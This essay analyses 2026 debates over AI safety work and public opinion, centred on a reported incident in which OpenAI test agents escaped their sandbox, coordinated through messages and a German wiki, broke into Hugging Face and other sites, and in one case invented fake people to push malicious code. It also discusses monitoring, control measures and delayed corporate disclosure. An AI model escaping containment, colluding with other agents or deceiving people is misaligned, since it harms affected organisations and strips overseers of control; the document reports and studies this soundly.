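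This is good evidence that executives did not invent the danger to sell shares, but it does not show that the rules they propose are good. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how one regulation can attract both sincere and self-interested supporters. Baptists backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because their legal competitors had to close. A chief executive can be sincere and self-interested at once. Outsiders can therefore judge a rule without settling Amodei's motives, by asking whether it would still protect people if the company that proposed it were hiding a fault. Compulsory inspection by outsiders passes this test, but letting the leading companies decide together how fast everyone may develop AI fails it unless somebody else checks what they agree.

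### Extinction and present harms

Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of unproven threats is more comfortable for Silicon Valley than talk of mass surveillance, data centres or military AI, which is "already used to kill people". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds that it does not matter whether the executives are sincere, because the subject is convenient for them either way. Lennard also finds the timing suspicious, because the September warnings came while opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

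In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic blames some of AI's harm on exaggerated claims about its abilities. He argues that people who hear AI is extraordinarily capable start using it in war and health care before it is ready, and that those who don't know the technology accept its mistakes. But a warning that AI agents lie and disobey should make a hospital more careful, unless its managers remember that AI is powerful and forget that it is unreliable.

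The critics' view has some support in existing law. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A medical model that harmed one patient in each of a thousand hospitals would probably fall outside that definition. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a society could have a well-paid profession of AI safety auditors who never examine a targeting system.

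Supporters of work on extreme risks can answer that concern about one danger need not reduce concern about another. So far, survey experiments provide little evidence that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. In the Quinnipiac poll, about two weeks after the chief executives' warnings, most adults still opposed a data centre in their own community. The political left is also divided over the distraction argument. Futrelle (2026) writes in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, that recent reports of AI's destructive power are a reason both to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

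Polls and experiments measure public opinion, however, not how legislatures divide their limited time. A committee that spends the autumn on superintelligence may not get to surveillance until spring. Counting hearings and bills on military AI and surveillance before and after September 2026 would test the worry that superintelligence displaces these issues better than another poll would.

The two sets of dangers also overlap. Shoker's list of neglected present risks includes AI systems that hack without anyone controlling them, which is what loss-of-control researchers study. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, separates real safety concerns from what she regards as unsubstantiated claims about extinction. According to the institute's *Press* page, she pointed *WIRED* to the established field of risk assessment, with its rigorous standards and methods. Her position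 would raise the standing of safety engineers who have worked on older technologies, and might lower that of people who specialise in superintelligence.

### The cost of caution

Accelerationists think that faster technological progress is the best way to improve human life, and that most restrictions on it do harm. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, such as those from disease and car crashes. Accelerationists can fairly point out that the people who die because a treatment came late are as hard to identify as the people whom a safety test saved.

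Some invented figures show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, and safety rules delay it by one year. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

1 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.012 percentage points.

If an accident would kill 10,000 people, the same delay would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if it made the accident impossible. An accelerationist who accepts this arithmetic must believe that the risk of extinction is practically zero or that the delay would do almost nothing to reduce it. A safety advocate must show that a particular rule reduces the risk, because on these assumptions a rule that only adds paperwork causes deaths.

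David Sacks, who was the White House AI czar until March 2026 and still advises President Trump, said of the alarm about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if they choose, but to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He also rejected a system of official approval for models. He thinks companies are already disciplined by market pressure and by product liability law, which lets people sue the maker of a defective product.

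Liability doesn't require anyone to predict every harm in advance, and it lets companies use cheaper ways to prevent harm when they find them. But a court cannot collect more than a company has, so liability has the same weakness as insurance for the largest disasters, and after an AI takeover there might be no courts to hear a claim.

Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily has a similar gap. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies to agree not to build it. But competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law, which is why the companies want a waiver from it. A company that slows down alone avoids this problem but loses its lead. A waiver that covered only safety measures and let regulators see every agreement would address much of his concern about a cartel.

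Governments can also combine liability with regulation. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 the European Union treats stand-alone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The European Commission can already restrict the sale of a dangerous model.

Some opponents of a slowdown worry about the wider economy, since AI has driven much of America's recent growth. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that the resources now going into AI would not otherwise sit idle, since electricians who build data centres, for example, could build something else. This is more reassuring about the long run than about the year or two in which people change jobs and investors lose money. The other work also would not replace whatever AI itself would have contributed.

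Yglesias also answers a challenge from the economist Tyler Cowen, who has asked people worried about AI for forecasts that an investor could act on. Yglesias has heard them advise buying shares such as Nvidia's, because they expect AI to become extremely powerful. Optimists give the same advice, so a rising share price cannot show which group is right about the danger.

### AI as a normal technology

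The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more moderate case against drastic caution in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species. If they are right, drastic policies meant to contain a superintelligence could do more harm than good.

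Their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, explains which policies worry them. They consider a government measure more "extraordinary" if it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. An emergency order that stopped a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it would do all three.

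Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that such an order would work for long. Controls on nuclear weapons have been very expensive, but they can work because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI needs nothing that is as easy to control, and competitors can match the best models within months. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict models that anyone can download, then access to companies' models over the internet, and perhaps what researchers publish. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals could use it. The government later relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

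Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society harder to damage than rely on prohibitions. Governments could pay experts to find and fix flaws in the computers of hospitals, schools and power grids. They could also screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against a biological attack whether or not the attacker had used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has been bad at this kind of work, because it requires many agencies to cooperate over years. A prohibition needs only one decision and puts the burden on unpopular companies.

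After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as hacking. But they still see the incidents mainly as a security problem. They write that known methods would have prevented the hack, and that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it.

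Some of the best-known critics of AI alarm want much more money for one branch of AI safety work, called control. Control techniques limit what an agent can do even if it pursues the wrong goals, for example by monitoring it or cutting off its internet access. These critics think an extra dollar for control would probably achieve more than an extra dollar for alignment. They would spend the money on research, on turning known techniques into usable tools, and on making companies use them. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

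Critics of the "normal technology" view mostly dispute its forecast. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as AI beginning to improve itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts such a discontinuity within two to ten years, and predicts that the resulting models will invalidate most arguments about what AI cannot do. In that case, hospitals might not have time to strengthen their defences, and the clumsy misbehaviour of early models would be a poor guide to how later ones behave.

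A government that does not know which forecast is right could start with measures that help under both. The Knight First Amendment Institute lists some that both camps support: transparency, audits, and legal protection for researchers who test models. Even temporary limits on a new model could be worthwhile if defenders, such as hospitals, used the time to fix their computers. If competitors catch up in six months, the value of the delay depends on how many have done so by then.

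### Nuclear power and the price of fear

Accelerationists often cite nuclear power as proof that too much caution can ruin a useful technology. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus partly support this view in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), which covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Construction costs rose rapidly in the United States but much more slowly in many other countries, and they fell in South Korea. The rapid American increase therefore came from something about how the country built and regulated its reactors rather than from nuclear technology itself.

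Safety rules were only part of the reason American nuclear plants became more expensive to build. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that. In recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Some of the supervision may have been there to satisfy inspectors, so regulation may also have contributed to the indirect costs. Still, fear alone is too simple an explanation. American costs had begun to climb steeply before the Three Mile Island accident, so alarm at that accident cannot explain the whole rise.

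The evidence that fear of nuclear power leads to deaths is stronger for the closure of reactors that were already running. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany shut roughly half of its nuclear capacity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022) that this cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of the cost came from air pollution deaths, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity.

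This example supports the accelerationists' warning about panic, but it is a poor argument against safety work. Germany was reacting to the Fukushima accident. If engineers had protected the plant from the tsunami, German reactors would probably have run for longer, and fewer people would have breathed coal smoke. Work that prevents a disaster also prevents the overreaction to it. The lesson for AI regulators is that they should count the benefits a rule delays as well as the accidents it prevents. A body responsible only for safety has little reason to count those benefits.

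### Safety work as cover for a race

Campaigners who want to halt the development of more powerful AI object to companies that promise to build superintelligence carefully. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, the title of a Current Affairs piece, sums up their attitude. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence to alchemy and call for an international ban. If nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe, a safety team may mainly reassure employees, customers and politicians who would otherwise demand that the company stop.

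The industry's history partly supports this complaint. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety as a reason for starting their companies, and both companies then joined the race to build more powerful AI. Research meant to improve safety has also made products better. Paul Christiano helped develop training on people's ratings partly as a step towards safer AI, and the method later helped turn language models into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that the work was beneficial on balance, and that it had probably not sped up AI by much because companies had other ways to make their models useful.

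Safetywashing is a related charge, and researchers have found a way to check part of it. *Safetywashing* (2024) asked whether tests that claim to measure safety really measure general ability. The researchers first gave each model a single ability score of the form

ability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ,

where each z is the model's standardised result on an ordinary test, such as mathematics or general knowledge. They chose the weights w so that the score captured as much as possible of the differences between models. Then they calculated how closely the results of each safety test followed this score.

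Across dozens of models and safety tests, many of the correlations between ability and safety results were high. A correlation of 0.9 means that differences in ability statistically account for about 81% of the variation in the supposed safety results. A company could then move up the safety ranking by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. The paper also warns that a low correlation does not make a test good, since the test may measure nothing useful.

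The 2024 results come from older models and tests, and researchers have since designed better tests. For *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Richard Ren and colleagues first established what a model believed and then pressured it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* (2026) also established what models believed first. Tests like these make it harder to present a more capable model as a more honest one.

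A high correlation does not always indicate trickery, either. A model that makes fewer factual errors is safer in a hospital even if the improvement came from general training. But the company should not ask for money or praise as if its safety team had produced the improvement.

Safety researchers have a good reply to the demand for a halt. A ban needs somebody to detect violations and decide when it can end. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence made scientific agreement about safety one condition for ending its ban, and scientists cannot reach that agreement without safety research. Tests also supplied much of the evidence behind the recent calls to slow down, and they led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

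This defence works only for research that could produce unwelcome results. Before a project starts, its team could write down which result would make the company stop and who would enforce that decision. If nobody can name such a result, pause advocates are right to suspect that the project is there to reassure people.

### Objections to the work and to the people who do it

Many critics would accept AI safety work if other people did it or chose its subjects. Noah does not want the companies to write the rules, and Shoker and Khlaaf want more attention to different dangers. Sacks has questioned METR's independence. According to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face incident. This partly answers Sacks, but METR still depends on the companies for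 access, which only a law could change.

Advocates who take these critics seriously should ask the public to value independent inspection, published results and disclosed funding, rather than to trust a company because it employs many safety researchers. They would also have to discuss the dangers that companies find awkward, such as military use, even if this lost them some allies in the industry.

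Accelerationists and pause advocates question the work itself, and more independent testers would not satisfy them. Accelerationists want to know what a test prevented and what it delayed, while pause advocates want to know whether a test could ever stop a company. Kapoor and Narayanan want evidence that money for alignment does at least as much good as it would if spent on control. Given these doubts, asking people to value "AI safety" in general makes little sense. People could reasonably value particular results, such as AI agents taking half as many forbidden actions, as long as they also hear how much those results cost and how much delay they caused.

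A pollster could find out which kind of objection is more common by describing the same test and cost to every respondent but randomly varying who runs it. Some would read that the developer tests its own model, and others that a government laboratory with a legal right to inspect it does. If support is much higher for the laboratory, people mainly distrust developers to test their own models. If support is low for both, they doubt that the test is worth the cost.

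## Do shocks last? The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents left the closed environment where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. This is the best test so far of the claim that incidents change minds about AI. If the claim is right, opinion and institutions should change, and the changes should outlast the news coverage. Less than five months have passed, so there is still little evidence on whether any changes will last.

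### What happened and who made it public

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It intended the agents to work separately and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they reached the internet, left messages for one another and looked for help with their test questions on other organisations' computers. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers.

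Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack as outsiders in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI safety, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their main findings, as reported in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), were that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to NPR, at most six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

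The investigators concentrated on a single week, 7–13 July. Techdirt quotes them as saying that their work did not cover the agents' earlier misbehaviour or the later break-in at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo and other researchers told NPR that the break-in at OpenAI was much more worrying than the one at Hugging Face. The public has to rely on OpenAI for information about the OpenAI break-in.

The facts came out over eight weeks:

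| What outsiders learned | When | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | 21 July | OpenAI |
| The trouble had begun in May | 5 August | Two OpenAI employees at a security conference |
| Hundreds of agents had worked together on the attack | 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators |
| Agents had also used a German wiki as a message board | Early September | Reuters and outside researchers |
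| Agents had reached at least 12 more websites | 9 September | Outside researchers |

OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after making the connection, but it was much slower to disclose the earlier events. In late May, one of its teams had noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The managers who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not know how significant these findings were, so they repaired the system and restarted the tests. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's executives first spoke publicly about the May origins at the August conference.

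Accounts of how OpenAI found out also differ. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staff did not realise the agents had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Both accounts are consistent with OpenAI's later timeline, in which an internal alert led the company to the agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

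The wiki case did more damage to OpenAI's credibility. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not disclosed the episode. *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* (Paganini, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that officials had known for weeks. By then two members of Congress had written to ask whether OpenAI knew of any similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer (Fortune, 2026).

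No US law seems to have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI safety incident to date. California's new law on safety incidents was in force at the time, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that it did not require the company to report the attack.

### Safety tests that went wrong

Other organisations soon reported their own cases. A Meta model, told to hack a fictitious company, broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Meta blamed a contractor, Irregular, for wrongly giving the model internet access. Anthropic attributed three break-ins by its models to the same mistake. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI targeted real people and organisations during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In the worst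 incident, an agent invented several fake people to persuade a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code.

These incidents may not raise the standing of safety work, because they happened during tests of dangerous abilities, which are part of that work. One happened at a government institute that exists to do it. A critic could fairly conclude that the testers need supervision before they need more money. Defenders of the testing can reply that the models had these abilities whether or not anyone tested them, and that criminals may soon have equally capable models. But that reply is convincing only if testers can contain what they test.

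People can also blame the incidents on the agents or on OpenAI. The phrase "rogue AI" suggests that the agents are the problem, which favours research into why they misbehave. The National (2026) quotes a critic who had expected somebody to go to prison and complained that the press was discussing "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. Techdirt also objects to the word "rogue". People who blame OpenAI may want fines and stricter security, and may see no reason to give its safety researchers more authority.

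### What the polls can show

To tell whether the incidents changed opinion, we need surveys that asked similar people the same question before and after, and there are few of these. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives the March result for the question that Quinnipiac University Poll repeated in September. The other results below come from Pew Research Center (2026), Gallup (2026), Britain's Office for National Statistics (2026), and a question that YouGov (2023) first asked in April 2023, about whether AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* has the result for late 2024, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the comparison by political outlook.

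| Question | Earlier result | Later result | Which 2026 events fell in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, 19–23 March 2026 | 53%, 24–27 September 2026 | The July incident and the September warnings |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity: liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 | The July incident and at least some September news |
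| The same: conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 | The July incident and at least some September news |
| The same: all adults (YouGov) | 46%, April 2023 | 36%, late 2024 | None |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 | None |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 39%, May 2026 | None |
| AI has more risks than benefits, UK (Office for National Statistics) | 25%, August 2024 | 38%, June 2026 | None |

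Only the Quinnipiac figures come from shortly before and shortly after the events, and they barely changed. With samples of 1,397 and 1,202 people, the true change could range from a fall of about six points to a rise of about two, and weighting widens this range a little. A large increase in this particular worry is therefore very unlikely.

YouGov's survey of Americans on 18–21 September, a week before Quinnipiac's, gave a different impression. Its report was titled *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The title fits liberals, whose concern about the end of humanity rose by 19 points. But that rise is measured from 2023, so we can't tell how much of it came after July 2026.

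Much of the growth in worry clearly came earlier. Gallup's figure rose by eight points in the year to May 2026, and the British figure by 13 points in less than two years. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after the September warnings, but Britons had been growing more worried before anyone had heard of the Hugging Face attack. An honest estimate of the incident's effect has to subtract this trend:

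effect = later result − (earlier result + yearly trend × years between).

If Gallup's figure had kept rising by eight points a year, it would have risen about three points between May and late September without any incident. A three-point rise over that period would therefore not be evidence that the incident changed opinion.

Important follow-up surveys are missing from the table. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked Americans the same questions in February–March and again from 16 June to 19 July. The second round ended two days before OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, so it is an almost perfect baseline. Pew's June survey is nearly as good. Both need a later round with the same wording before they can show whether the incident changed opinion.

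### False trends from different questions

Comparing surveys that asked different questions can exaggerate changes in public opinion. Before the incident, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In September, a *Politico* poll found that about two-thirds of adults saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). The difference does not mean that fear more than doubled over the summer, because someone who puts the risk at 20% could truthfully answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

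Comparing different pollsters' questions about speed can mislead in the same way. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January Fox News poll in which 59% thought AI was moving too quickly. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the share at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives AP-NORC's October figure of 64%. Treated as a single trend, these figures would suggest that alarm rose by 12 points in the spring and that the escaped agents of the summer then reduced it.

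The pollsters also find their respondents differently. Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers, while YouGov questions people who have signed up to take surveys online. Roser leaves out online opt-in surveys because their results can be badly biased. A constant bias would distort a trend less than a single figure, since it would affect both ends of the comparison, but the mix of people who sign up can change over three years.

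### Why some answers moved and others did not

Agreement on some questions had little room to rise. In September 91% of adults told Quinnipiac that guardrails for AI were important, so that figure could have risen by at most nine points. If worry follows a bell curve and an incident makes everybody more worried by a fifth of a standard deviation, agreement would rise from 91% to about 94%, and a poll of 1,200 people could easily miss the change. On a question that starts at 55%, the same shift would raise agreement to about 63%, which Quinnipiac would almost certainly have detected. This "ceiling effect" may hide changes in support for safety rules, but it does not explain the flat result on daily harm.

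The difference between the polls is probably due to their wording. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, but the agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that most Americans never use. Someone could read about the attack, become frightened of AI agents, and still find a chatbot handy for planning meals. YouGov asked about the end of the human race, which is much closer to what the incident seemed to reveal, so answers to its question are more likely to change.

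Partisanship can also hide a change, because a rise in one group looks smaller when averaged with a group that has not moved. In YouGov's September survey, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. President Trump opposes a slowdown, and his supporters may have taken their view from him. But the party gap existed before the incident. Roser notes that in Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The gap also depends on the question. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and the two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain" of it.

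Salience may have changed even if beliefs did not. Jain's survey, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, provides a baseline from before the incident. Only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. About 2% did so and also thought extinction from AI likely, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. Voters who thought extinction likely were therefore hardly more likely to rank AI highly. Roughly 7% of them did, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and the difference means little with such small, rounded numbers. If shocks work by raising attention, this link should have strengthened since. Asking the same two questions again would show whether it has.

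### An incident, a resignation and two chief executives

Suppose that every survey had found a clear rise in September. It still would not tell us what caused it. Outside researchers published their report on the wiki on 4 September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the 8th. The next day, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported another set of discoveries, and on the 12th the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown. *Politico*, CBS News, YouGov and Quinnipiac all published or conducted polls within about two weeks of that. The change in any of their results would be a sum:

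change = effect of the incidents + effect of the resignation + effect of the executives' calls + everything else.

A poll measures the total and leaves four unknowns. "Everything else" includes an election campaign in which candidates were arguing about data centres.

More frequent polls would have helped, but only somewhat, because small changes in opinion take large samples to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point rise on a question that splits the public about evenly, a pollster needs about 4,400 people in each round. Separating the effect of the wiki report from that of the resignation would have required one round of that size between 4 September and the morning of 8 September, and another immediately afterwards.

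Some of these events also helped cause others. Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot that had made agreements between companies more feasible, and Dario Amodei gave it as a reason for changing his mind about a slowdown. If their statements frightened the public, the attack was partly responsible, and its effect reached voters through people who understood it. On this evidence, it is hard to treat disasters and experts as competing explanations for why people change their minds.

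An August survey would have come closest to isolating the effect of the Hugging Face incident, because the public knew about it by then but not about the wiki or the resignation. CBS News' September poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That question fits the incidents better than almost any other, and an August result for comparison might have made it much more informative.

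### What institutions did

Institutional changes are easier to date than opinions, but many announcements describe only what somebody intends to do. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of incidents, records that Alabama opened an official investigation in August. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. These and the other main responses had got this far by early December:

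| Response | Who | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests | OpenAI | Done | OpenAI |
| Pause in training the newest models meant for release | OpenAI | Done, but temporary | OpenAI |
| Automatic shutdown when a model seriously misbehaves | OpenAI | Goal | OpenAI |
| Rules for disclosing misbehaviour by models | OpenAI | Promised in September | SiliconANGLE |
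| New standards for testing models safely | Irregular | Promised | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| State investigation | Alabama | Opened | OECD |
| Formal investigations | European Commission | Planned | Bloomberg |
| Hearings in the House of Representatives | Pat Ryan | Promised if Democrats won the House | Fortune |
| Compulsory independent testing and disclosure of incidents | Greg Casar, the other member of Congress who wrote to OpenAI | Demanded | The National |

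OpenAI did the most and acted fastest. One of its new rules gives safety staff something close to real power over the work. When the monitoring system raises one of its most severe alerts, the people on call should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. A similar rule might have stopped the agents in May, two months before they reached Hugging Face. The company also moved staff to security and alignment, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It accepted "significant cost and delays to frontier research", which makes these changes a more credible signal than its statements about safety.

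OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the protections it gives to customers can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in the same test. Such results make prevention visible, and few companies publish them. But the monitoring estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI has since made the monitor better at recognising the behaviour in this incident. A fairer trial would use misbehaviour that the monitor's designers had never seen.

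The response from government was weaker. Casar and another member of the minority party demanded mandatory testing within days of the first disclosure, but their demand did not commit anyone else. Ryan's promise of hearings has become more important because the Democrats have won control of Congress, according to a question in The Economist/YouGov poll of 20–23 November. That meets his condition, and it remains to be seen whether the hearings will take place. The White House has announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models but is not publishing it, according to AI Safety Newsletter, so outsiders cannot tell whether it gives testers any authority.

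The European Commission has stronger powers than any American body, but lawyers quoted by The Next Web in October argued that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests like OpenAI's. If they are right, the law applies to a model only once it goes on sale, and these incidents happened before that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) listed disclosure standards among the questions the incidents had left open in August, before the public learned about the wiki.

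There is little sign so far that the incidents brought new money for safety work outside the companies. METR received $71 million in commitments over the six months to August, but most came before the attack, so the attack cannot explain much of that sum. The clearest new spending is inside OpenAI, on computing power and staff time for monitoring.

### How the incident measures up as a focusing event

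Thomas Birkland's conditions for a focusing event help explain why institutions moved more than the public did. The Hugging Face attack seemed sudden to outsiders, but it did not stay rare. Similar cases came out almost every week in August, and by September an escaped agent was a familiar story. The attack did reveal the possibility of greater harm, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". But the actual harm was small and fell on a software company, not on a town or a group of patients. Nobody could photograph the victims as Helen Taussig had photographed the children injured by thalidomide.

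The incident falls furthest short of the condition that officials and the public learn of an event at the same time. The slow release of the facts may have had two opposite effects. It gave OpenAI time to prepare its explanation, so the public saw the most alarming numbers together with a list of remedies. It also kept the story in the news for two months, and the company looked worse each time somebody else disclosed something first. A complete account on 21 July might have caused a bigger shock but kept the story in the news for less time.

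Under these conditions we would expect a modest effect on the public, and the surveys are consistent with that. The people who changed course quickly could read the agents' messages or talk to someone who had. This effect is real but smaller than the public alarm that supporters of the disaster view expect.

### What would show that the effect lasted

Worry about AI has faded before. YouGov's figure was 46% in April 2023, shortly after the open letter that called for a six-month pause. It was 43% when YouGov (2023) asked again that November, and 36% by the end of 2024. Nobody had asked the question before the letter, so we can't tell whether the letter had raised worry to 46%. Still, worry fell ten points in 20 months while AI was improving quickly, which suggests that the mood of September 2026 may not last.

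Two surveys cannot distinguish a shock that is wearing off from one that is settling at a new level. Three can, at least in principle. Suppose that the part of the effect that will not last halves every h months. The effect after t months is then

E(t) = L + (E(0) − L) × 2^(−t/h),

where L is the part that lasts. If worry stood 10 points above its old trend at first, 6 points after six months and 4 points after a year, the temporary part is halving every six months and L is 2 points. Most of the shock would be gone, but not all of it. Real polls have errors of about three points each, so in practice researchers would need larger samples, or several series that agree.

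The most useful survey series already exist. Quinnipiac could repeat its question in March 2027, Gallup in May and Pew in June, each one year after its last survey before the incident. Using the same months would remove any seasonal pattern and avoid the height of an election campaign. A third round of Annenberg's survey would be even more useful, because its second round ended so close to the disclosure.

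The best test of whether a shock has lasted at companies is what they do when safety slows their work again. OpenAI could publish how often its severe alerts go off, how often staff pause the work within 30 minutes, and how often a manager overrules them. If the alerts continue but staff stop pausing work, the effect of the July events has faded, even if the written rule is still in place.

Outsiders can measure the time between a company's discovery of an incident and the incident's publication without the company's help. The gap was one day for the link to Hugging Face, about ten weeks for the warning signs of late May, and several weeks for the wiki, where it ended only when reporters and researchers found the posts. If the gap for the next ten incidents is a few days, and the companies make most of the announcements, the events of 2026 will have changed how the industry behaves.

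## Do media coverage and messages change minds?

Journalists reported on OpenAI's escaped agents for two months in 2026, yet Americans were about as likely in September as in March to say that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. This fits a distinction that media researchers make between agenda-setting, in which coverage changes what people think about, and framing, in which it changes how they think about it. Coverage could therefore make people think about AI more without changing their opinions of it, and a new frame could change their opinions while AI stayed near the bottom of voters' priorities.

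### How the news sets the agenda

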